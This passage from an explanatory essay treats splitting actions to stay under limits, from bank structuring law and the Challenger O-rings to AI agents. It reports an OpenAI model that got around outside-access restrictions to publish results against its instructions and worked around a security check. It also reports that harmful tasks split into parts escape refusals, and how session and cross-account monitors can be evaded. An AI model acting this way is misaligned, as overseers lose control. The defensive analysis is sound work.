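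A specification also has to measure time in the right units. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes a temporal monitor that counts observations, and notes that limits in physical time would need timestamps. If a rule allows ten messages per 100 observations, an agent that runs ten times as fast can send ten times as many messages an hour.

Sapien, a system from Google, can express the widest range of sums. A language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, before the agent reads any outside data. If the user asks the agent to refund whoever sent money last week, the policy can require it to look up the transactions first, then pay only a listed sender the listed amount. When a policy allows repeated calls, Sapien stores them in a list, and later conditions can inspect that list with ordinary Python code, which could add up the amounts. Languages designed for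 proofs in advance restrict such comparisons to keep verification decidable, but Sapien evaluates its conditions only while the agent runs.

To test the policies, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in a benchmark of short tasks. On a full set of longer tasks, they ruled out 65%, compared with 32% for a simple list of permitted tools. The policies control the order of calls but not their timing, so they don't limit rates. Each policy covers only one task, so any total it keeps resets with the next request.

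## Splitting transactions and projects to stay under a limit

Sapien starts a new total with each request, so a user could split one large payment into several requests that each stay under the cap. People also split bank deposits, gifts and building projects to stay under limits, and legislatures and courts have spent decades deciding when to add the pieces together.

### Salami tactics

Political scientists use the term "salami tactics" when one side takes something large from another in slices too small to provoke resistance. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon more and more of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, suspected that a child invented the method. In his example, a child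 who has been told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in it. He then stands up and starts wading, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

Schelling explains that every commitment has a threshold below which nobody will act on it. No government starts a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across its border. An invader can therefore begin with an intrusion that looks accidental, withdraw if anyone objects, and go a little further next time if nobody does.

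Suppose the defender loses 1 with each slice and 10 by resisting. A defender who looks only at the latest slice never resists, and after 30 slices has lost 30. Resisting at the start would have limited the loss to 10, but this helps only if more slices are coming. If the defender thinks there is a probability $p$ of 30 more, resisting prevents an average loss of $30p$, which exceeds 10 only when $p$ is above one third. The invader keeps the defender's estimate of $p$ low by making each intrusion look accidental.

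Schelling suggests reacting unpredictably, even to some intrusions that don't seem worth it. If the defender reacts to one slice in ten at random, an invader has a 4% chance of taking 30 slices without a reaction. Waiting can make resistance harder. In a formal model by the political scientist James Fearon, a state's chance of winning a war depends on how much territory it holds, so each concession also weakens its position in the next dispute. In the model's only equilibrium, one state loses territory through a series of small concessions.

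### How US banks add up cash

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government. A limit on single transactions would be easy to avoid, so an aggregation rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a bank to add up all the cash that one person pays in during a business day, at any of its branches, and compare the total with the limit. The bank must do the same for cash paid out. Weekend deposits count toward the next business day, so a shop that deposits $4,000 on Friday night, $4,000 on Saturday and $4,000 on Sunday is treated as having deposited $12,000 on Monday.

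The rule applies only if the bank knows the transactions are by or for the same person. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that administers the reports, says in *Currency Transaction Reporting* that this depends on all the facts and circumstances. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) gives the example of two companies that deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day. If the bank has determined that they don't operate independently, it should report an $11,000 deposit.

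Someone with $50,000 in cash can still avoid a report by depositing $9,000 a day, or by visiting several banks in one day. *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), also in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires other businesses to report more than $10,000 received in one transaction or in several *related* ones, even if those fall on different days. A car dealer who receives $6,000 on Monday and another $6,000 on Thursday for the same car has to report it. This works for a dealer, who knows what each payment is for, but a bank clerk usually doesn't know whether today's deposit is related to yesterday's.

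### The crime of structuring

Congress filled this gap in 1986 by making structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a report, a crime. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, drug traffickers had been laundering money this way, and courts in several parts of the country did not consider it a crime. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General definitions* covers transactions "in any amount", on one or more days, at one or more institutions, by people acting alone or together. It doesn't require a running total, because the purpose of avoiding a report makes the transactions illegal.

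The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned a man who lost $160,000 playing blackjack in Nevada. He returned with $100,000 in cash to pay down the debt, and the casino told him it would have to report any cash payment above $10,000 but not a cashier's cheque. It lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying cheques for $9,500 each. He paid off $76,000 with eight of these cheques. A few weeks later he gave three other people cash to buy more. The government did not claim that he had obtained the cash illegally.

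Ratzlaf admitted wanting to avoid the reports. But the statute punished only those who violated it "willfully", and the Court ruled five to four that prosecutors had to prove he knew that splitting was illegal. Justice Ginsburg argued that splitting isn't always sinister. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because larger deposits could lead to a tax audit, and someone else might split deposits for fear that a report would attract burglars. People also split payments legally to reduce tax. Under a US law of 1862, a cheque for $20 needed a two-cent stamp, but two cheques for $10 needed none.

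Justice Blackmun's dissent pointed out that a person can commit this offence only if they know about the reports and set out to prevent one. He didn't think such conduct was innocent enough that prosecutors should also have to prove the person knew it was illegal. The ruling forced prosecutors to drop many pending cases, and defendants began to challenge their convictions. Within nine months, Congress sided with Blackmun and removed the requirement that structuring be done "willfully". Prosecutors now have to prove only that someone acted to avoid a report.

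### Seizures from lawful businesses

The government can also confiscate structured money without charging anyone. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) reviewed how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power from 2012 to 2014. Its report, *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), covers a random sample of investigations, including 278 in which TIGTA could establish where the money came from. In 252 of those (91%), TIGTA found no evidence of an illegal source or any other illegal activity. Investigators had established tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231, owners lost $17.1 million.

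Agents relied mainly on patterns in bank records. Of 235 seizure applications and similar documents, 89% listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86% listed transactions on consecutive days. But 29% also listed some above $10,000, which suggests that those customers didn't always mind being reported. In 37% of the documents, the bank had already filed a report because deposits on the same day added up to more than $10,000. Agents interviewed the owner before the seizure in only six cases.

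Keeping deposits under the limit is weak evidence of money laundering on its own when few businesses launder money. Suppose 1% of 10,000 cash businesses launder money, and all of them keep their deposits under the limit. If 5% of the honest businesses do the same, the businesses with this pattern will include 100 launderers and 495 honest businesses.

In 229 interviews, 141 owners knew about the form and admitted to structuring by deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. These admissions should be treated with some caution because agents had told only five owners of their right to remain silent. Another 54 owners offered reasonable explanations, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could hold. In 43 of these cases, TIGTA found no evidence that agents had considered the explanation. The IRS replied that the law does not require the money to come from illegal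 activity. TIGTA agreed, but noted that the IRS's own manual describes seizure as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises.

The agencies involved may have had a financial reason to pursue easy cases. State and local police who took part could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million that owners forfeited in structuring cases between 2012 and 2015, $25.3 million went to other agencies.

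In October 2014, shortly before the *New York Times* reported on the seizures, the IRS adopted a policy of not seizing lawfully earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. The Justice Department announced a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil seizures fell from 171 in the 2014 fiscal year to 22 the next year. In 2016 the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting owners to apply for their money back, and it had received 454 applications by the time of TIGTA's report. A bill to restrict such seizures was reintroduced in Congress four days after the report appeared, according to Money Laundering News (2017). The Taxpayer First Act of 2019 allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money comes from an illegal source or if someone structured it to hide another crime.

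The threshold has stayed at $10,000 since the reporting system began, as the Senate Banking Committee (2025) noted. That amount in 1970 had the buying power of more than $80,000 today, so the limit now applies to much more ordinary business. The proposed *STREAMLINE Act* in the U.S. Congress would raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (September 2026) reported that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds. A higher threshold would spare many honest businesses, but at $30,000 it would also let a launderer deposit $29,000 a day without a report.

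### Environmental review

Developers can also split a project to stay under a limit. European Union law requires an environmental assessment for projects likely to have significant effects, and governments often use size to decide which projects those are. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice considered Irish thresholds for planting forests and extracting peat. The forestry rule added up neighbouring areas that the same developer had planted within three years, but several developers could each plant up to 70 hectares side by side without anyone assessing the whole forest. No peat project had ever had an assessment, although extraction was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court ruled that a country using such thresholds must prevent developers from avoiding assessment by splitting projects, and must take account of the projects' cumulative effect.

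*Commission v Spain* (2004) dealt with a 13-kilometre section of a 251-kilometre railway project. The Court refused to judge the section by its own length, because a government could then exempt any long railway by building it in short pieces.

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required agencies to include cumulative effects, meaning a project's effects combined with those of other past, present and foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. They also barred agencies from dividing a significant action into parts to make it count as insignificant. The first Trump administration removed the definition of cumulative effects in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its regulations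 altogether, leaving each agency to follow its own procedures. The council's guidance now notes that the statute requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects and doesn't use the word "cumulative".

The Supreme Court narrowed the duty further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. Opponents argued that the agency should have fully assessed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Court ruled that it didn't have to, because these would be separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies about how far an assessment should extend. Agencies must still consider the effects of the project itself, even if they occur years later or far away. American law therefore still covers deferred harm from a single project, but gives agencies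 much more freedom to leave out harm that accumulates across several.

Some of the older duty probably survives, because the Supreme Court has not overruled *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). In that case, the Court read the statute itself as requiring an agency to consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region.

### Tax on the whole transaction

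American tax courts have a more general remedy for splitting, the step-transaction doctrine. It allows a court to treat several formally separate steps as one transaction and tax the result. Courts use three tests:

- *Binding commitment:* was the taxpayer already obliged to take the later steps when taking the first?
- *Mutual interdependence:* would each step have been pointless without the others?
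- *End result:* were the steps parts of a plan to reach a particular outcome from the start?

US law lets a person give each recipient a certain amount every year without paying gift tax or using up their own lifetime allowance. When the amount was $10,000, a mother could give her son $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 on 1 January. The *Ratzlaf* opinion mentions this as a legal way to split a gift. In *Heyen v. United States* (1991), by contrast, a woman gave blocks of shares worth just under $10,000 to more than two dozen people, nearly all of whom passed them on to her family. The appeals court treated the shares as direct gifts to the family.

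The mother used the period that Congress had chosen, and her son did receive a gift in each year, whereas the intermediaries in *Heyen* never really received gifts. The doctrine lets courts correct the description of what happened, but it doesn't let them replace the calendar year with another period.

### Choosing what to add up

These rules differ in what they count, over what period, across whose actions, whether they ask about intent, and what happens when someone exceeds the limit:

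| Rule | What it counts | Period | Whose actions | Intent | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank cash reports | Cash in or cash out at one bank | One business day | One person's, if the bank knows | Irrelevant | A report |
| Structuring offence | No total needed | No limit | Anyone's, alone or together | Decisive | Prison, fine or loss of the money |
| EU project review | Effects on the environment | No fixed limit | All developers' | Irrelevant | Assessment before approval |
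| Step-transaction doctrine | Steps of one deal | No fixed limit | Everyone's in the deal | Decisive in the end-result test | Tax on the whole deal |

Intent matters most where the consequence is severe. A bank can report an honest customer by mistake without doing much damage, so the reporting rule can ignore the customer's reasons. But seizing the money in a shop's account may ruin the business, and the record from 2012 to 2014 shows the harm that can result when agents infer intent from a pattern of transactions and seize the money before asking questions.

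Ginsburg's shopkeeper, who deposits $9,500 twice a week, never exceeds the one-day limit. She now commits a crime if she does this to avoid an audit, but not if she does it because her insurance won't cover more cash, although her bank records are identical in both cases. A seven-day sliding window would count $19,000 and trigger a report every week, whatever her reasons. She would lose nothing by splitting her deposits or explaining them, but the government would receive 52 more reports a year about an honest shop.

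Several people acting together defeat a rule that keeps a separate total for each person. The structuring offence covers Ratzlaf's three helpers if they knew what the cash was for, because they then shared his purpose. It would not work against the Irish forests, where each developer may have planned only to plant 70 hectares. A rule can catch that kind of harm only by counting what happens to the land, whoever does it. But one developer's permission then depends on what the neighbours have already done, and the last to apply may bear the consequences of everyone's planting.

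Splitting across institutions that share no data is harder still to detect. Each bank that sold Ratzlaf a single $9,500 cheque would have counted only $9,500 from him, however long a period it checked. If eight banks had to guarantee between them that nobody could move more than $10,000 a day unreported, and none could see the others' records, each would have to report anything above $1,250. A ninth bank would lower the figure again. The banks could instead keep a shared total, but their customers would lose some privacy. The casino could also have added up Ratzlaf's cheques, since they all ended up there, but a launderer can send money to many destinations. A monitor that sees only one AI session at a time has the same problem as a single bank.

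The law can tolerate such gaps because it doesn't have to stop every scheme in advance. Investigators can collect records from all the banks afterward and question the people involved, and the prospect of punishment deters some people from trying. A formal guarantee has to rule out every harmful sequence of permitted actions before it happens. If the insured shop and a launderer make the same deposits, a rule based only on amounts and dates must either permit both or stop both. Engineers could have the system refer totals above the limit to a human reviewer who can ask about purpose. The guarantee would then hold only if the system waited for the reviewer's decision and the reviewer never approved a harmful sequence.

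## AI agents whose actions each pass inspection

Most safeguards on AI agents check one request or action at a time. Through refusal training, a model learns to decline harmful requests. With permission prompts, the user must approve sensitive actions, such as deleting files, before the agent takes them. Filters are separate programs, often smaller AI models, that read each message or action and block those they classify as harmful.

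Suppose an office agent copies a customer list into a project folder on Monday because someone needs it for a report. On Thursday, a colleague asks the agent to make the folder public. Both requests are ordinary, so the model doesn't refuse them and the filter doesn't block them. The colleague then approves a permission prompt to publish the project folder, not knowing that this will make the customer list public.

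An agent that still had access to Monday's conversation might have noticed the problem. But Thursday's request started a new session, and these safeguards had no record of the old one. They also had no information about what the requests were for, so the log would look the same if a thief had arranged both steps on purpose.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, found that six of the seven agents they tested refused 88.3–96.4% of harmful tasks when they received them whole, but only 5.5–16.6% when they received the same tasks in parts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation whose organisers split up their work in the same way.

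### OpenAI's long-running model

A sequence of actions can also go wrong when the user means no harm. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes how this happened with one of the company's own models, built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI was testing the model internally, with limited access and under monitoring.

In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only on an internal channel, but participants in the public benchmark it was working on were asked to publish theirs. The model spent an hour getting around the restrictions on outside access and then published its results. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

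In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem. A security check blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around it. The model told the user what it was doing and also explained it in its written reasoning.

Publishing the results was a single forbidden act, which a stronger barrier would have stopped. The other case better illustrates OpenAI's main point that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Anyone reading the whole session would have found the model's explanation, but the check tested each action for only one warning sign.

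OpenAI paused access and rebuilt the safeguards. It turned the failures into new tests. Its models had tended to lose track of their instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a trajectory-level monitor, which reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the agent is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. This helps when an agent goes further than its user wanted, but it would not stop a user who is directing the harm, because that user would tell the agent to continue.

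OpenAI tested the new safeguards by re-running a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that everything they missed was of low severity, but it gave no detection or false-alarm rates. A run without an alarm may have contained no misbehavior to catch, because the model's choices are partly random and the rebuilt environment may differ from the original. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards around these incidents, so the test provides little evidence of how well they would catch unfamiliar failures.

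The severity ratings are also debatable. One of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out.

OpenAI then restored limited access, and said in July that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. However, it relies partly on the monitor to detect circumvention.

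### Monitors that read a whole session

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) measured how often misuse was detected, though in much shorter sessions. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 transcripts of an agent dealing with a user and various tools. In some, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. Others contain a *prompt injection*, a malicious instruction in text that a tool returns, such as an email. The benchmark also includes harmless transcripts for comparison. The language model Gemma 4 completed all the transcripts and simulated the tools, so no real system was at risk.

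Each monitor follows a transcript as it unfolds and gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10. A score at or above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. Pramod and colleagues allowed only thresholds at which a monitor flagged at most 10% of the harmless transcripts, then counted how many harmful transcripts each monitor flagged.

They also checked whether the first alarm came at the right time, between the agent's first commitment to a harmful action and the moment it carries out the attacker's goal. In one 72-message transcript, this period runs from message 25, when the agent decides to send a fraudulent email, to message 68, when it sends stolen data to the attacker. The results with Gemma 4 as the monitor were:

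| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | First alarm on time | Injections caught | First alarm on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's latest message | The action | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole session | Purpose of the tasks | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | – |
| Whole session | Agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Quotes from the session | The quotes | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

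A monitor that saw one message at a time detected 78% of split tasks, and reading the whole session raised detection to about 95%. The first figure is already high because the agent does something plainly harmful at some point in most of these transcripts. The AI model that labelled them found no such action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful split-task transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues left those 105 out of the detection rates. The rates therefore exclude the sequences most relevant to this section, in which every step is innocuous.

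Giving a monitor more context doesn't help if it judges the wrong thing. Every injection transcript contains the malicious instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. A monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation gave the highest possible score to 63% of the harmless transcripts, so no threshold could separate them from the harmful ones. Asking the same monitor about the agent's latest action instead solved the problem.

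Nearly all the badly timed alarms on split tasks were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message that the agent had not yet sent. An early alarm may help a provider prevent harm, but it also interrupts people who have not yet caused any.

### False alarms among a million sessions

A false-alarm rate of 10% is far too high for a large service, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million harmless sessions and 100 harmful ones, and its monitor flags 80% of the harmful sessions and only 1% of the harmless ones. That makes 80 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so one alert in 126 is true. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take one person about 42 working weeks.

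Better detection would barely change this. If the monitor caught all 100 harmful sessions, only 1% of its alerts would be true. Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a much bigger difference:

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | All alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 100,080 | 0.08% |
| 1% | 80 | 10,080 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,080 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 80 | 180 | 44% |

The benchmark results give little reason to expect lower false-alarm rates soon. When Pramod and colleagues tightened the false-alarm limit to 2%, five of the six main results with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold. A monitor using Qwen3.6 caught 54% of split tasks at a false-alarm rate of 1.3%. In the provider's traffic, that would produce about 13,000 alerts, of which 54 would be true.

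The 1.3% false-alarm rate comes from only about seven alarms in 525 harmless transcripts, so the real rate could easily be half or double that. Researchers would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no alarms to show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is below 0.01%.

Real traffic also includes harmful requests that the agent refuses. Pramod and colleagues made transcripts in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28–48% of these because of what came earlier in the session. The monitor that judges purpose flagged 82–99% with nearly every model, often because the agent named the harm when refusing. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm follows. A provider might still want to know who is making such requests, but each alert takes up a reviewer's time.

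A second monitor can reduce the number of alerts that reach reviewers. If it checked the 10,080 alerts and passed on 90% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive 72 true alerts and 100 false ones. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If the second monitor passed on half of the first one's false alerts, 5,000 would remain.

The number of false alarms a provider can accept also depends on what happens after an alert. With OpenAI's monitor, users are asked to review their own sessions, so a false alarm briefly interrupts one person. Closing an account on the same evidence would repeat the mistake of the tax agents who seized shopkeepers' money before asking about their deposits.

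### Linking sessions from different accounts

An attacker who can open new accounts also gets more chances. If a monitor catches 80% of attempts and treats each account separately, someone who makes ten independent attempts has an 89% chance of getting through at least once.

Anthropic identified the 2025 campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their own monitor does this while the sessions are still running:

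1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the request and its context into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of similar requests from all users. The request joins the closest cluster or, if none is close enough, starts a new one.
4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block the new request.

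The system links sessions by their content, without needing evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. Comparing each request with cluster centres also takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic. They hid attacks spread over several accounts among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. At the higher ratio, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.47% of the harmless conversations. The best ordinary monitor caught 55% at the same false-alarm rate.

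The advantage narrows as the harmless traffic grows. The provider with a million harmless sessions has 10,000 for every harmful one, compared with 100 in the harder test, so the improvement there might be much smaller. The 65.8% also includes attacks in which the monitor blocked only one part, even a late one.

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They found that parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, so the final version compares each request with several related clusters. The monitor also caught people who repeatedly tried to talk a model out of its refusals, because they reused similar wording across accounts. The 89% figure assumes that every attempt is independent, but attempts often aren't, and a monitor that remembers earlier ones can use this to detect them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that someone who works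 hard enough at disguising the parts can still avoid detection.

Summaries can reveal other patterns. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic monitors agents that operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions, then summarises groups of those summaries. One account that posts a product review is unremarkable, but a summary of 5,000 accounts might show that they all praised the same product on the same day. Sumers and colleagues call the method promising but early research. One weakness is that the model has to decide what matters in each session before it has seen the others. In the office example, a summary of Monday's work might read "prepared a report" and leave out the customer list.

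None of this helps if the parts go to different companies. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that tracking each user fails if someone uses several accounts or different models for different parts. Clustering by content can deal with several accounts at one provider, but no provider sees requests sent to its competitors. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unknown agent after an incident. An investigator places randomly chosen markers in material that the agent will read, then asks each provider to search a short period of its logs for them. This fails if the agent's provider does not take part, or if the agent runs on the attacker's own computer and so leaves no provider logs.

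### Privacy, cost, delay and ordinary work

Linking sessions requires a provider to process everyone's conversations to find a few harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and warn against treating their detection results as proof that these monitors are ready to control real traffic. A provider can reduce the intrusion by storing embeddings or summaries instead of full conversations, though both may still reveal private information. It can also delete its records sooner, but if it deletes them after 30 days, the monitor has a 30-day horizon, and an attacker can wait longer than that between the parts of an attack.

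Reading whole sessions also takes a lot of computation. A monitor that re-reads everything at each new message has to read 465 messages for a 30-message session, and about half a million for a 1,000-message session. In tests of four types of prompt, asking monitors to reason at greater length made those using Qwen3.6 produce 38 to 113 times as much output and slightly reduced their accuracy. Monitors using Gemma 4 became slightly more accurate, but produced 49 to 80 times as much output.

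A monitor that waits for evidence to build up has to let some harmful steps through. At the setting where Brown and colleagues' monitor caught 85% of attacks, the slowest 1% went on for at least 25 harmful turns before an alarm, compared with about 37 for an ordinary monitor. Stopping an attack at turn 25 may prevent the worst of it, but it can't recover data leaked at turn 10. Providers could hold irreversible actions, such as payments and publication, until they have reviewed the whole session, but honest users would have to wait too.

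The hardest cases are those in which every part is ordinary work. Kothamasu and colleagues ran the parts of their harmful tasks through three filters one at a time. Each filter classed about 97% of the parts as benign, and people who checked a sample nearly always agreed. A monitor given all the parts together may detect the plan, but only if the plan leaves a recognisable trace. As with the unclassified facts about the secret flight, someone first has to realise that the combination is dangerous.

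Sometimes AI agents collectively cause harm that nobody planned. Suppose 10,000 landlords each ask an AI agent what rent to charge, and the agents all suggest slightly more than the neighbours are asking. Rents rise across the city, although no landlord intended this and no session contains anything wrong. A monitor that clustered the sessions would find 10,000 people asking a normal question, so someone would have to measure the rents to notice the harm.

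## Gradual drift toward the limits of safe operation

Each landlord's agent compared its rent with the neighbours' asking rents that week, not with rents from a year earlier. Organisations often judge risk in the same way. They compare a new practice with the current one, find it only slightly worse, and then judge the next change against the new practice.

### Pressure from cost and workload

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the firm goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload becomes unbearable; and beyond the third, people can lose control of a dangerous process. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers look for ways to save effort, and together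 these pressures gradually move work toward the third boundary.

People notice savings in money and effort every day, but they may get no sign that they are approaching an accident. Hazardous systems usually have several defences, so dropping one has no visible effect. Suppose a ferry has three independent precautions against sailing with its doors open, and each fails once in 100 sailings, so all three fail together once in a million. If the crew drops one precaution to save ten minutes, the rate rises to one in 10,000. At 1,000 sailings a year, the crew still has a 90% chance of a year without an accident, and may conclude that the precaution was unnecessary.

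Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987. His diagram of the causes includes added equipment, overloaded lorries, too many passengers, the design of the berths and pressure to save time. Different people made these decisions, each trying to run one part of the operation cheaply, and none of them could see how far the others had already weakened the ship's defences. He argued that in such cases, preventing the final mistake would probably only delay the accident until something else set it off.

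He expected people to use up any extra safety margin, and gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Safety campaigns can counter this, but only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. On a ferry, for example, a light on the bridge could show whether the doors are shut.

A simulation in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift that Rasmussen described. This confirms that his assumptions lead to drift, but not that real organisations fit those assumptions.

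### The shuttle's O-rings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts on 28 January 1986. She found that NASA engineers had seen the warning signs, reviewed them officially and accepted them. This differs slightly from Rasmussen's account, in which people may not know that they are getting closer to danger. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* credits Vaughan's 1996 book with popularising the term "normalization of deviance".

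The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each "field joint" between segments, and another pair sealed the joint at the nozzle. Neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened over the next 24 flights. These were the main events, with erosion in thousandths of an inch:

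| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Primary ring in a field joint eroded by 53 | Not reported at the top-level review for the next flight |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol puts the possible maximum at 90, and flights continue |
| STS 51-C, January 1985 | Gas gets past primary rings in both boosters and heats a secondary ring for the first time | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
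| STS 51-B, April 1985 | Primary ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 171 and never seals, secondary eroded by 32 | NASA restricts launches, then waives the restriction for each flight |
| STS 61-A, October 1985 | Gas gets past primary rings in two field joints | Not mentioned at the top-level review for the next flight |

Some evidence supported the decision to keep flying the shuttle in 1984. Thiokol had calculated that O-ring erosion could not exceed 90 thousandths of an inch, and a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had held in a laboratory test. That left a margin of only about 5%, and in April 1985 the erosion reached nearly twice the calculated maximum.

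Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, testified that reviewers asked whether the latest damage was within their "experience base". This standard loosened whenever the damage got worse, because the worse damage then became part of the experience base. A commissioner suggested that Mulloy had raised his criteria as the damage grew, and had kept flying after the damage passed the predicted maximum. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the ring that never sealed.

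A safety test was making the problem worse. Before each flight, technicians pumped air into the joints to check for leaks, and the air could blow holes in the putty that protected the rubber rings. During the flight, these holes focused hot gas on the rings. NASA raised the test pressure because the putty could hide a leaking ring at low pressure. The Commission's flight table lists heat or gas damage in a field joint on one of the first nine flights. After the test pressure for those joints went up to 200 pounds per square inch, six of the next 15 flights had such damage. Thiokol and NASA knew that higher pressure meant more holes but accepted this to make sure that the rings could seal.

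Cold was the other danger. The night before the launch, managers saw no pattern in the temperatures of the flights with damage, which ranged from 53 to 75°F (12 to 24°C). But they left out the undamaged flights. Field joints had damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. The four cold flights all came after the pressure increase, which might explain part of this difference. But even among the 15 flights after the increase, all four cold ones had damage, compared with two of the 11 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the six damaged ones would be about 1%.

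*Challenger* launched with its joints at 31°F. Thiokol's engineers had first advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight, but their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about that advice. The rule "stay within experience" had been too weak for erosion, but it would have stopped this launch if NASA had applied it to temperature.

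The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, called NASA's reasoning "a kind of Russian roulette", in which surviving one flight became a reason to worry less about the next. Vaughan disagreed. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that engineering analysis as well as the successful flights had convinced people it was safe to fly, and she called the process "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

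Vaughan is right that the engineers based their judgment on more than luck. But Feynman's criticism of the weight they gave to successful flights still applies. Like the self-driving car's million miles without an intervention, 24 flights without a disaster were only weak evidence that the risk was low.

### Written rules that nobody follows

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, an Army officer who studied the accident, blamed "practical drift", which Princeton University Press describes as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

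At NASA, the official standard changed, whereas in practical drift the written procedure stays the same but people stop comparing their work with it. The procedure then offers no protection, and it can add to the danger if one group relies on another to follow a rule that the other dropped long ago.

### The arithmetic of a moving reference point

Suppose a regulator approves any change to a product that adds no more than 5% to the risk of the latest approved version. If the original risk is $r_0$ and every change uses the whole allowance, the risk after 20 changes is

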